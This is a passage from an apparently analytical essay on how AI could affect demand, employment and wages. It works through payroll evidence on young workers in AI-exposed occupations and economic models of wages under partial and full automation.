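| Unsold output | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Workers cut their spending by 54 and owners raise theirs by only 24, so 30 goes unsold. Firms respond by producing less, which lowers everybody's income and spending again. Output stops falling at about 909, where household spending of 609 plus the usual 300 is enough to buy everything produced. Owners still earn more than they did at the start. Brady asks what would happen if AI turned out to be fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand, and the table shows that both can happen at once.

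A productivity boom would make the gap larger. If AI also raised what the economy could produce to 1,050, and workers still received 540, households would spend 690. Investment and government purchases would then have to rise from 300 to 360 to buy everything else. Flight puts American investment in AI at $650 billion, or 2 per cent of GDP. That would be 20 in this example, a third of the additional 60 needed. The spending rates are invented, but the example shows that the dispute is about how quickly income shifts and how quickly other spending fills the gap.

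### What could fill the gap

Investment is the most obvious way to sustain demand, since owners may use profits they don't consume to build data centres, factories or houses. Flight argues that owners still spend some of their income, though a smaller share than workers do, and that profits can also be reinvested or taxed. He thinks AI would cause a sustained contraction only if adoption sped up markedly, machines replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing, investment absorbed very little of the profits, and computing power grew without limit.

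An ordinary recession does not require everything on that list. In the table, a shift of 6 per cent of income is enough to cause one, even though most people keep their jobs. Spending would stay depressed for decades only if automation were near-total, but a slump of two or three years only requires the gap in spending to open faster than anyone fills it.

Flight also identifies a limit on the speed of layoffs that the memo omits. Rapid automation would increase demand for chips and electricity, which would raise their prices. Once the computing power for a task costs more than paying a person to do it, firms have no reason to replace the person. This limit protects workers less and less as firms build more chips and power stations.

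Many of the memo's critics doubt that change would happen as fast as it predicts. Anil Kashyap, an economist on the Kent Clark Center's panel, said that the scenario has large organisations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible". In *Contra Citrini7*, Loeber disputes the memo's prediction that AI will undercut estate agents. He writes that people have forecast the end of that job for 20 years, yet his own agent recently earned about $50,000 for roughly ten hours of work that Loeber could have done himself. Habit and regulation have protected the job from software much simpler than AGI. These are good reasons to expect delays in many industries, although a firm founded around AI has no existing organisation to change.

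The panel's poll asked finance experts whether a productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61 per cent were uncertain, 29 per cent disagreed and 10 per cent agreed. These answers give the critics less support than they might seem to, because the question was about share prices rather than a recession. An economist could disagree and still expect a recession. An economist could also agree without expecting one, because a firm can lose its market to a cheaper rival while the economy grows.

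A central bank can encourage borrowing and investment by cutting interest rates. Citrini argues that this recession would not correct itself as others do, because its cause is AI rather than a temporary excess of construction or inventory. Lower rates would not stop AI from doing office work, but the central bank can succeed without restoring those jobs if total spending rises enough for employers elsewhere to hire. In Citrini's memo, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent within four months, which would normally make mortgages and new buildings cheaper.

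However, the central bank might be late to cut rates. A week before his reply, Flight (2026) argued in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that AI investment, tariffs and lower immigration were making higher near-term inflation more likely. A central bank fighting inflation from data-centre construction would be slow to cut rates in response to unemployment among workers such as accountants. Rates also cannot go far below zero. Government payments to households that spend most of their income would raise spending more directly, if the government could agree on them in time.

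Prices may also fall as production gets cheaper. This helps nearly everyone who has an income, because the same money buys more, but it does little for a country whose income has moved abroad. The memo describes such a case in India, where software firms that export more than $200 billion of services a year lose their contracts to AI. The money that American customers used to pay Indian programmers goes instead to AI companies and chip makers, mainly in other countries, and the rupee falls by 18 per cent in four months. World income need not fall, because every payment is income for someone, but the recipient may live in another country and not benefit from the same government's policies.

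### Debts that depend on salaries

Lower prices don't reduce what people already owe. Suppose the product manager from the memo has a 30-year mortgage of $500,000 at 6.5 per cent. She pays about $38,000 a year, which was 21 per cent of her old salary but is 84 per cent of what she earns as a driver. If she and many of her neighbours have to sell their homes, house prices fall, and other borrowers end up owing more than their homes are worth. Banks that expect losses lend less, even to people whose jobs are safe.

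Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) highlights the memo's warning about the American mortgage market, which it puts at $13 trillion. Office workers with high salaries normally count as safe borrowers, so lenders may have prepared least for losses in this group. The critics' arguments about total income do not remove this danger. Higher dividends can offset lost salaries in the national accounts, but the shareholders who receive them have no reason to pay the mortgage of a manager who has lost her salary.

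The memo's earlier defaults come instead from software companies that lose customers to AI. Investment funds have lent heavily to these companies, a business known as private credit. In the story, Zendesk, a real company that sells customer-service software, defaults on $5 billion of loans in 2027. This could happen even if every displaced worker kept up with their payments. The fund managers say at first that they can absorb the losses, because their investors cannot suddenly withdraw money as bank depositors can. But some of the money comes from life insurers that the managers own, so the losses reach the retirement savings of ordinary households.

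Citrini puts private credit at more than $2.5 trillion, so the $5 billion default and an imagined downgrade of $18 billion of software debt each involve less than 1 per cent of it. The mortgage market is about five times as large. A crisis as large as the one the memo describes would therefore probably require widespread mortgage defaults, which would happen only if many well-paid people went a long time without comparable work.

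The memo argues more convincingly that spending figures would look normal while the problem grows, because high earners can live on savings for two or three quarters after losing a job. Citrini adds that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and estimates that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Lost salaries alone can hardly explain a fall that large. Even if white-collar workers did all the discretionary spending, and those who lost their jobs stopped completely, the fall would be about 2 per cent. The rest would have to come from pay cuts and from people who still have jobs but are afraid of losing them. The memo describes this fear, which a government could reduce by promising support before the layoffs come.

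### When the young save less

A slump caused by weak spending lasts months or years. *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes a decline that takes generations and can happen even if firms sell everything they make.

In one model, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Some of the young write software, which firms combine with physical capital to produce goods. Technological change then makes old code stay useful for longer. At first this causes a boom, because durable code is worth more and firms pay programmers well to write it. But as code accumulates, each new programmer competes with everything that earlier programmers wrote. A chess program that beats every human, for example, leaves little work for anyone writing a new one. Pay falls, the young save less, and the next generation starts with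 less capital. In the bleaker simulations, national income first rises and then sinks below its original level, and wages fall with it.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows which assumptions matter. Let output be

Y = A·K^a·(L + M)^(1−a),

where A, K and L stand for technology, physical capital and workers as before, M is now the work that old code does in place of workers, and a is the share of income that goes to physical capital. Workers save a fixed part of their wages, which becomes the next generation's capital. Retired people own the capital and the code, and spend everything they receive. Now suppose that code arrives that can do as much work as all the workers together, so that L + M doubles and stays doubled. The table sets output and wages before the change at 100.

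| | Output, if a = 60% | Wage, if a = 60% | Output, if a = 40% | Wage, if a = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| When the code arrives | 132 | 66 | 152 | 76 |
| One generation later | 103 | 51 | 136 | 68 |
| Two generations later | 89 | 44 | 130 | 65 |
| In the long run | 71 | 35 | 126 | 63 |

Output jumps at once because the code adds to production, while wages drop because workers now compete with it. Lower wages reduce saving, so the next generation has less capital and earns still less. Output ends up below its starting point if production relies heavily enough on physical capital, which in this version means that a is above one half. In the conventional figures, all capital together receives about 40 per cent of American income, so the right-hand columns are closer to the present economy. In those columns, wages fall by more than a third in the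 long run, but output stays above its starting point.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda find a similar dependence in a related model of robots. Harm to later generations is more likely in their model if traditional capital is an important complement to labour. In some versions, small improvements in robots make people worse off in the long run, while large ones make them better off. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's fear of "so-so" automation.

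In an earlier paper, *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) apply the argument to skills as well as machines. Each new generation inherits less of both, which lowers its wages further. The decline eventually levels off, but until then each generation may be worse off than the one before. They also show that suitable transfers between generations could leave every generation better off.

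The weakest assumption is that only workers save. If the owners of the code saved the same fraction of their income from it as workers save of their wages, capital and output in the simplified model would both eventually double and wages would return to where they began, whether a is 40 or 60 per cent. This change turns a long-run fall in output of 29 per cent into a doubling. In practice, rich households and companies save a great deal, and a country can also borrow from abroad. Korinek and colleagues go to the other extreme in their scenarios for 2030 and assume that the supply of capital responds strongly to higher returns. *Robots Are Us* therefore shows that better technology can make later generations poorer, but not that this is likely.

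The same owners cannot cause both kinds of decline at once. Spending is too weak if they save much of their new income and nobody borrows or invests it, while capital shrinks if they consume nearly all of it. Interest rates would help distinguish the two cases because weak spending pushes them down, as in the memo, whereas scarce capital makes each remaining machine more valuable. In the simplified model, the return on physical capital eventually doubles. Persuading owners to consume more would help an economy that could not sell its output, but it would worsen a shortage of capital.

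## What labour-market data show so far

American payroll records up to June 2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI of the kind Citrini imagined, but the youngest workers in some occupations have fallen well behind. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused.

An occupation's exposure to AI is an estimate of how much of its work current AI could do or speed up. The estimate is based on tasks rather than actual use, so an exposed worker's employer may never have bought any AI. Workers are displaced when they lose their jobs because machines have taken over their tasks. Reduced hiring means that firms are taking on fewer people, whether or not AI is the reason.

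If a company has 100 junior programmers, 30 leave during the year and it hires only 20 replacements, it ends up with 90 without dismissing anyone. It may have hired fewer because AI now writes the code, but high interest rates, lost customers or managers who work from home and cannot train beginners could have caused the same drop.

### The youngest workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers on those payrolls each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

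Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If exposed occupations had kept pace, they would employ 1.10 times as many young people as in 2022, but they employ only 0.89 times as many. The gap is therefore

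1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19 per cent.

Only about half of this gap is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that did not happen. Of every 100 workers in this age group in 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs. By June 2026 the number of exposed jobs had fallen to about 51. Had it grown at the same rate as the number of less exposed jobs, it would have reached 63. Less exposed jobs rose from 43 to 47, so the age group as a whole lost only 2 per cent of its jobs. The gap also overstates the net loss if people who would have become programmers took less exposed jobs instead, because each of them reduces the exposed group by one and adds one to the less exposed group.

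Workers of this age held only about 7 per cent of the jobs in ADP's data in 2022. A shortfall of 12 jobs for every hundred of these workers is therefore a little under 1 per cent of all jobs in the data, which is easy to overlook in the totals.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations are leaving or losing their jobs less often than in 2022, and the rate of these departures has fallen at least as much for them as for other young workers. Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post that he worries about a labour market "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers", according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026).

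Two comparisons point towards AI as a cause. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent, so these occupations are not simply in decline. The losses are also concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find, from records of Claude use, that employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automation. The effect shrinks steadily with age and is close to zero for workers over 50. Beginners may be more affected because they mostly offer knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well, while older colleagues have learned from practice.

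### Other explanations for the gap

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) calls the claim that AI is already taking entry-level jobs "flawed". One rival explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut back anyway.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

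| Difference between occupations allowed for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference, though the measure of sensitivity to them comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected the production of goods. Leaving out computer occupations also changes the estimate little, but controlling for education cuts it by half or more. Of the four figures in the bottom two rows, only −9.1 is distinguishable from zero, and only marginally.

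It is hard to decide which row to believe, because the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of a degree. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so there are few comparable jobs. The smaller estimates, which allow for education, are better if the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimates are better.

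Employment trends from before ChatGPT are also a reason for caution. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic rise. The remaining 17 or so took relative employment below its earlier level, and most of that further decline came after interest rates had stopped rising.

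The gap may also be this large only among ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. A gap of nearly 20% between young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations is therefore credible for offices like those in ADP's records, but not for the whole country.

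### Remote work

People new to a job need more supervision than experienced staff, and supervision is harder to give from a distance. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) calls this a persuasive reason why the spread of remote working might have hurt beginners. Remote working would also affect office work more than manual work, as AI would.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When the paper estimates the effects of AI and remote work together, remote work still predicts a fall in early-career hiring, but the estimate for AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

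The effects of AI exposure and remote work are hard to separate because most work that people can do from home is done on a computer. Occupations with only one of these features help distinguish them. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, are fairly exposed to AI but have to work on site. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed on-site occupations too, so remote work cannot be the whole explanation.

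Brynjolfsson and colleagues also replicated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. In the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires after they controlled for remote work. The two studies therefore probably disagree because they use different data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, and define juniors by role rather than age. Payroll records are better evidence of who got a job, but they cover one country and one company's customers. Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

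### Danish workers and American graduates

Exposure measures only estimate who uses AI, so it is better to ask workers directly. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly official records through December 2024. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing changes in earnings and hours among people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that did not.

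Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported that they were more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Employers did, however, give workers different tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the result also held for early-career jobs and for the heaviest users.

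This is strong evidence against a large early effect in Denmark. But if AI lowered demand for a whole occupation, workers who did not use it would be hurt too, and comparing them with users would miss the shared loss. The records also end in 2024, but that cannot fully explain the difference from the American results, because the gap in the ADP data was already large by then.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use the Current Population Survey, the American government's monthly household survey, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than during the rest of the year, so they compare 2026 with earlier summers. They find that unemployment did not jump in 2026 and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young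 people without a degree.

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but are not actively looking. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but that broader measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu find some link across occupations between remote work and unemployment in 2026. This fits Lambert and Schindler's argument, though it does not show that remote work caused the unemployment.

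Graduate unemployment can stay flat while jobs exposed to AI disappear, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, though not as a programmer. The household survey also covers few people of any one age and occupation, so it could miss a modest effect. *All Quiet on the AI Front*, by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, finds that, among workers of all ages, unemployment has risen about as much for exposed workers as for others. On three of its five measures of exposure there is no significant difference, and on the other two the most exposed workers' rate rose by an extra 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

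### What happens to people who lose exposed jobs

Reduced hiring hurts people looking for a first job, while layoffs hurt people who may have mortgages and skills specific to one occupation. In October 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published estimates of how people who lose their jobs fare. According to NDTV Profit, people who have lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 have taken about a month longer to find work than others who lost their jobs. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over, and three weeks for younger people.

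The age pattern after layoffs is the reverse of the one in hiring. Experienced workers in exposed occupations seem fairly safe while employed, but they are out of work longer if they are laid off. Goldman's comparison includes layoffs from these occupations whether or not AI caused them, so an accountant whose firm went bankrupt counts the same as one whose work a machine took over.

Goldman estimates that AI could eventually displace about 15 million American workers, or 9 per cent of the workforce. Its economists also found, in employment data going back to 1979, that displacement by technology has often come in waves during recessions. This is probably because a firm with strong sales has little reason to disrupt its work, while one that has to cut costs may reorganise around machines it could have used earlier. Low displacement during an expansion is therefore limited evidence that it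 will stay low in a recession.

### The reasons employers give

Employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts through September 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. NDTV Profit puts this at about 21 per cent of all announced cuts, which implies a total of roughly 570,000. Most job losses are never publicly announced. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 to 2025, or about 2.5 million a year.

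A company's layoff announcement gives the explanation it wants investors, staff and customers to believe, and using AI sounds better than having hired too many people or having weak sales. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat, since until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. His investments give him his own reasons to play down job losses. A company might also cut staff to pay for its AI spending, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs but is not doing the jobs that were cut.

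A manager may also sincerely believe that AI can do a job when it cannot. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an opinion piece hostile to the AI industry, cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who expects bosses to replace people with AI that cannot do their jobs because a salesman has convinced them that it can. These workers would still lose their pay, but their employer would eventually have to hire again or accept worse work. A record of whether firms refilled the jobs would therefore be more informative than the reason they gave for cutting them.

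Layoff announcements can also understate the effect of AI because they leave out workers that firms decided not to hire. In the ADP data, reduced hiring accounts for the whole gap.

### Why faster work does not mean as much more output

Programming is among the occupations where AI has spread furthest, and its output is relatively easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

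Bottlenecks can explain much of this difference. Suppose a new version of an app takes 100 hours of work: 40 writing code and 60 deciding what to build, testing it and dealing with customers. If AI triples the speed of coding, the 40 hours become about 13 and the total falls to 73. The same team can then release about 36 per cent more versions. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 60 hours would limit the increase to 67 per cent. The extra versions also have little value if users don't want to install them.

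Firms are also adopting AI more slowly than the popularity of chatbots suggests. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that close to half of American workers use AI, but the share of firms using it rose only from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census question. A chatbot may help an employee finish a report an hour early, but her firm needs fewer people only if it reorganises the work around that hour. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, claimed in October 2026 that AI had so far brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", Truthdig reports.

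Pay has changed less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same firm, base pay has grown somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed work, so pay may have adjusted in ways they cannot observe.

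### Small effect, or the start of a large one

Korinek and colleagues point out that the small overall changes in the labour market so far are consistent with two futures. AI's effect may stay small, or the economy may be at the beginning of a much larger change, such as their extreme scenario, in which unemployment is nearly 12 per cent in 2030.

Faster growth in the gap for young workers would favour the second reading, but there is little sign of it so far. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and is now 19 per cent by the same measure. The Indian Express compares the new figure with 13 per cent, which came from a different method. The gap grew by about half a point a month up to July 2025 and by slightly less afterwards, even though AI models kept improving.

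More recent figures show a similar pattern. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated on 21 October 2026, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen faster over the past year than its average rate since ChatGPT's release. But their employment in the least exposed fifth has also weakened.

| Yearly change in employment, ages 22–25 | Since November 2022 | Past year |
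|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

The difference between the two groups averaged 5.8 points a year for women but was only 1.8 in the past year. For men it narrowed from 5.2 to 4.2. This looks more like a poor job market for young people in general than an accelerating effect of AI. However, the least exposed fifth accounts for only about 6 per cent of the jobs in the sample, so its figures may be erratic.

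Losses spreading to experienced workers or a higher rate of dismissals in exposed jobs would be a more serious sign. There are faint hints of both. The dashboard shows a weaker version of the same pattern for workers up to age 34, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

Data on firms' output would help to identify why they are hiring fewer juniors. A firm that hires fewer because AI does their work should produce as much as before, whereas one that has lost customers should produce less. To check this, economists need to know which firms use AI, but the firms in ADP's records are anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compare states, and find that young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs fell most where Claude use is highest. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.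 The Danish records link individual workplaces' use of AI to their workers' earnings, and extending them beyond December 2024 would show whether the effect is still close to zero.

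## What happens to wages when machines can do all the work

The data on jobs cover AI that can do only some of people's work. No country has AI that can do all of it, so economists use models to work out how AGI would affect wages. In these models, wages could rise forever, collapse, or stay flat while the economy grows, depending on whether people still do some tasks, how fast capital can expand, and whether land and energy run short.

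### When some tasks stay human

If machines can never do certain tasks, and firms can build as many machines as they like, automation raises wages. Korinek and Suh derive this result in a model where tasks differ in complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. By this measure, walking over uneven ground is far more complex than adding up a spreadsheet, although people find it easy. At any moment, machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, while people can do all tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the numerical examples.

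As with earlier machines, automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but displaced workers crowd into those tasks, where each extra worker adds less than the one before. The gain outweighs the loss only if machines are plentiful. If capital were unlimited, the wage would be

wage = A / (1 − share of tasks automated)²,

where A is what a worker produces without any machines, and the exponent of 2 comes from the elasticity of 0.5. Automating half of all tasks would raise the wage to four times A, and automating 90 per cent would raise it to a hundred times A.

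People stop adding capital once its return only just covers wear and compensates them for delaying consumption, which Korinek and Suh put at 14 per cent a year in total. The table applies their formulas and illustrative values to two extremes, one with no new capital and one with as much as people would ever choose to build. Korinek and Suh prove that the actual wage lies between the wages in these two cases. The wage starts at 100, when machines can do 61 per cent of tasks.

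| Tasks machines can do | Wage with no new capital | Wage if capital expands fully | Capital this requires (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 70% | 86 | 147 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 48 | 278 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 33 | 916 | 18 |
| 99% | 33 | 75,700 | 1,760 |
| 100% | 33 | 33 | no limit |

With no new capital, the wage is already at its lowest level when machines can do 84 per cent of tasks. By then there are so many workers for each machine that some of them do work a machine could do, and their wage equals the return on a machine. If capital expands fully, the wage rises faster and faster until machines can do the last task, then drops all at once. The figures for 99 per cent show how much of the wage can depend on the few tasks that still need people. They are not a forecast, since nobody expects an economy to build 1,760 times its present capital before machines can do those last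 tasks.

The level of 33 is less reliable than the drop itself, because it depends on the assumption that a unit of capital does exactly as much of an automated task as a worker does. Trammell objects in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that theory does not determine the level at which wages would settle, and that Korinek and Suh get a low one through an arbitrary choice of what to hold constant. The table also holds technology, A, fixed, and if A doubled, the wage after the collapse would double too.

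### The race between automation and capital

Until machines can do every task, wages depend on how fast capital grows compared with automation. In one scenario, machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year but never finish, because some tasks are always too complex for them. With Korinek and Suh's values, wages in this scenario grow in the long run as follows.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Yearly wage growth |
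|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation benefits workers up to a rate of 9 per cent a year, because there is plenty of capital ready to take on new tasks. Between 9 and 18 per cent, capital cannot keep up, and further acceleration slows wage growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse even though human tasks never run out. The growth rates are far higher than any on record because the illustrative values give machines working alone a return of 50 per cent a year before wear. The order of the cases is therefore more informative than the numbers.

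The labour share has a lower threshold than the wage. It settles at a positive level if automation stays below 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent it goes to zero while wages keep growing, because output grows by 18 per cent a year and wages grow more slowly. (The proposition as printed gives a labour share of one for this case, but its own growth rates imply zero.)

Machines would eventually be able to do every human task if there is a limit to how complex those tasks can be, which is plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. AGI arrives when machines pass that limit, and wages then collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, the range Hinton gave in 2023. In the slower case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything, after which the economy grows by 18 per cent a year.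 In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years.

In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then begin to recover around the ninth year as capital accumulation catches up with automation. A government could not tell from the initial fall alone whether wages would recover. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of workers who can still do what machines cannot may earn increasingly high wages, while everyone else is paid what it would cost to use a machine instead.

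All this assumes a single household that owns everything and saves out of its whole income. If saving came mainly from wages, automation could lower wages and so reduce the saving that funds it, as in the saving spiral of *Robots Are Us*. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes a point called breakaway, after which saving out of the income from machines is enough to pay for further automation. Beyond that point, falling wages would no longer slow automation by reducing its funding.

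Physical work may be one kind of work that never runs out for people. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which production is half cognitive and half physical and computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labour's share of income falls from 100 to 50 per cent. They can do all the physical work after 92 years, and the share falls to zero. If machines could never do some essential physical task, the share would stay at 50 per cent. That figure follows from the example's assumed elasticity of one, at which each half of production always receives half of the income. The dates are also a poor guide, because the example assumes a workforce of only half a million people. But a gap of about 80 years between the two kinds of automation would last longer than a working life.

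*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests two more candidates: checking the work of AI systems and deciding what those systems should aim for. Both draw on people's experience of living in the physical world. The paper calls this advantage "strictly provisional", because AI may acquire a substitute for that experience by simulating physical and social situations.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing power

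Restrepo assumes that AI can do every task if it has enough computing power, and asks what people would then earn. He uses "bottleneck" for work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, because its price would otherwise rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Other work is "supplementary", meaning that people may value it but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

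Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. If they used computers for everything except farming, output of everything else would grow with computing power while the amount of food stayed the same. The price of food would then rise until it was profitable to move some computers into farming. The price of supplementary work does not rise like this, so people may keep some of it if they cost less than the computers that could replace them.

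Once computers can do all bottleneck work, a worker is worth the computing power she saves:

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to do her job.

People in supplementary jobs that firms have not automated earn less than this, because at a higher wage firms would use computers instead.

Wages do not necessarily go to zero as AI gets more efficient. If a machine can do a baker's job for £20 a day this year, £10 next year and £5 the year after, whether her wage also falls depends on whether AI is improving at baking alone or at everything. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who each produce £100 of goods a day, and 800 units of computing power. At first it takes 8 units to do one worker's job, so the computers do the work of another 100 people. The number of units needed then halves three times as AI improves at everything. The last column shows the case where AI improves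 only at baking. All amounts are in pounds of constant purchasing power.

| Units needed to replace a worker | Output per day | Daily value of one unit | Wage | Labour share | Baker's wage if only baking improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | £20,000 | £12.50 | £100 | 50% | £100 |
| 4 | £30,000 | £25 | £100 | 33% | £50 |
| 2 | £50,000 | £50 | £100 | 20% | £25 |
| 1 | £90,000 | £100 | £100 | 11% | £12.50 |

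If AI becomes twice as productive at every task, half as many units can replace a worker, but each unit produces twice as much, so its owner can charge twice as much for it. The cost of replacing a worker therefore stays the same, and so does the wage. Since output grows, the labour share falls.

If only baking improves, a unit of computing power still earns £12.50 in the rest of the economy, so the baker's wage halves with each improvement. Her wage approaches zero only if she can do no other work. If she can also drive a van, and replacing a driver still takes 6 units of computing power, she can earn £75 by driving.

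Building more computers does not push the wage to zero either. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed positive level, because its owner can always use it to produce goods. Trammell similarly argues that if a robot can do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, power companies will be able to charge a lot for that electricity because it can produce so much.

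The labour share still goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Today's computers would therefore match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, a negligible number beside 8 billion people. The long-run estimate he cites for computers is 10^54 operations a second. All human brains together would equal at most about one part in 10^26 of that. Wages could be higher than today's and still be too small a share of income to show up in the national accounts.

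Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot reduce total wages below what people earned before it. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced goods as they used to. If they produced more there than they earned outside, moving them would raise the economy's output, and in competitive markets they would already have moved. The argument applies to workers as a group, so people with certain skills can still earn less than before. It also fails if the zone needs anything scarce besides people, such as land.

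Restrepo's argument is compatible with Korinek and Suh's model, in which the wage falls by two thirds. He compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power, and his model has no other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker without machines produces A, and the wage after full automation is also A. Wages today are higher than A because machines are useless without people to do the remaining tasks, and AGI would remove this advantage. The wage floor in Restrepo's argument may therefore be far below what people earn now.

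The path of wages also depends on the type of transition. If computing power is scarce when AI learns a new task, firms automate it gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers whose other tasks have already been automated may then be paid very well for the last one, until AI masters it and their pay suddenly drops.

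### When only the labour share falls

The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it falls only if the labour share falls by a larger factor than output per worker rises.

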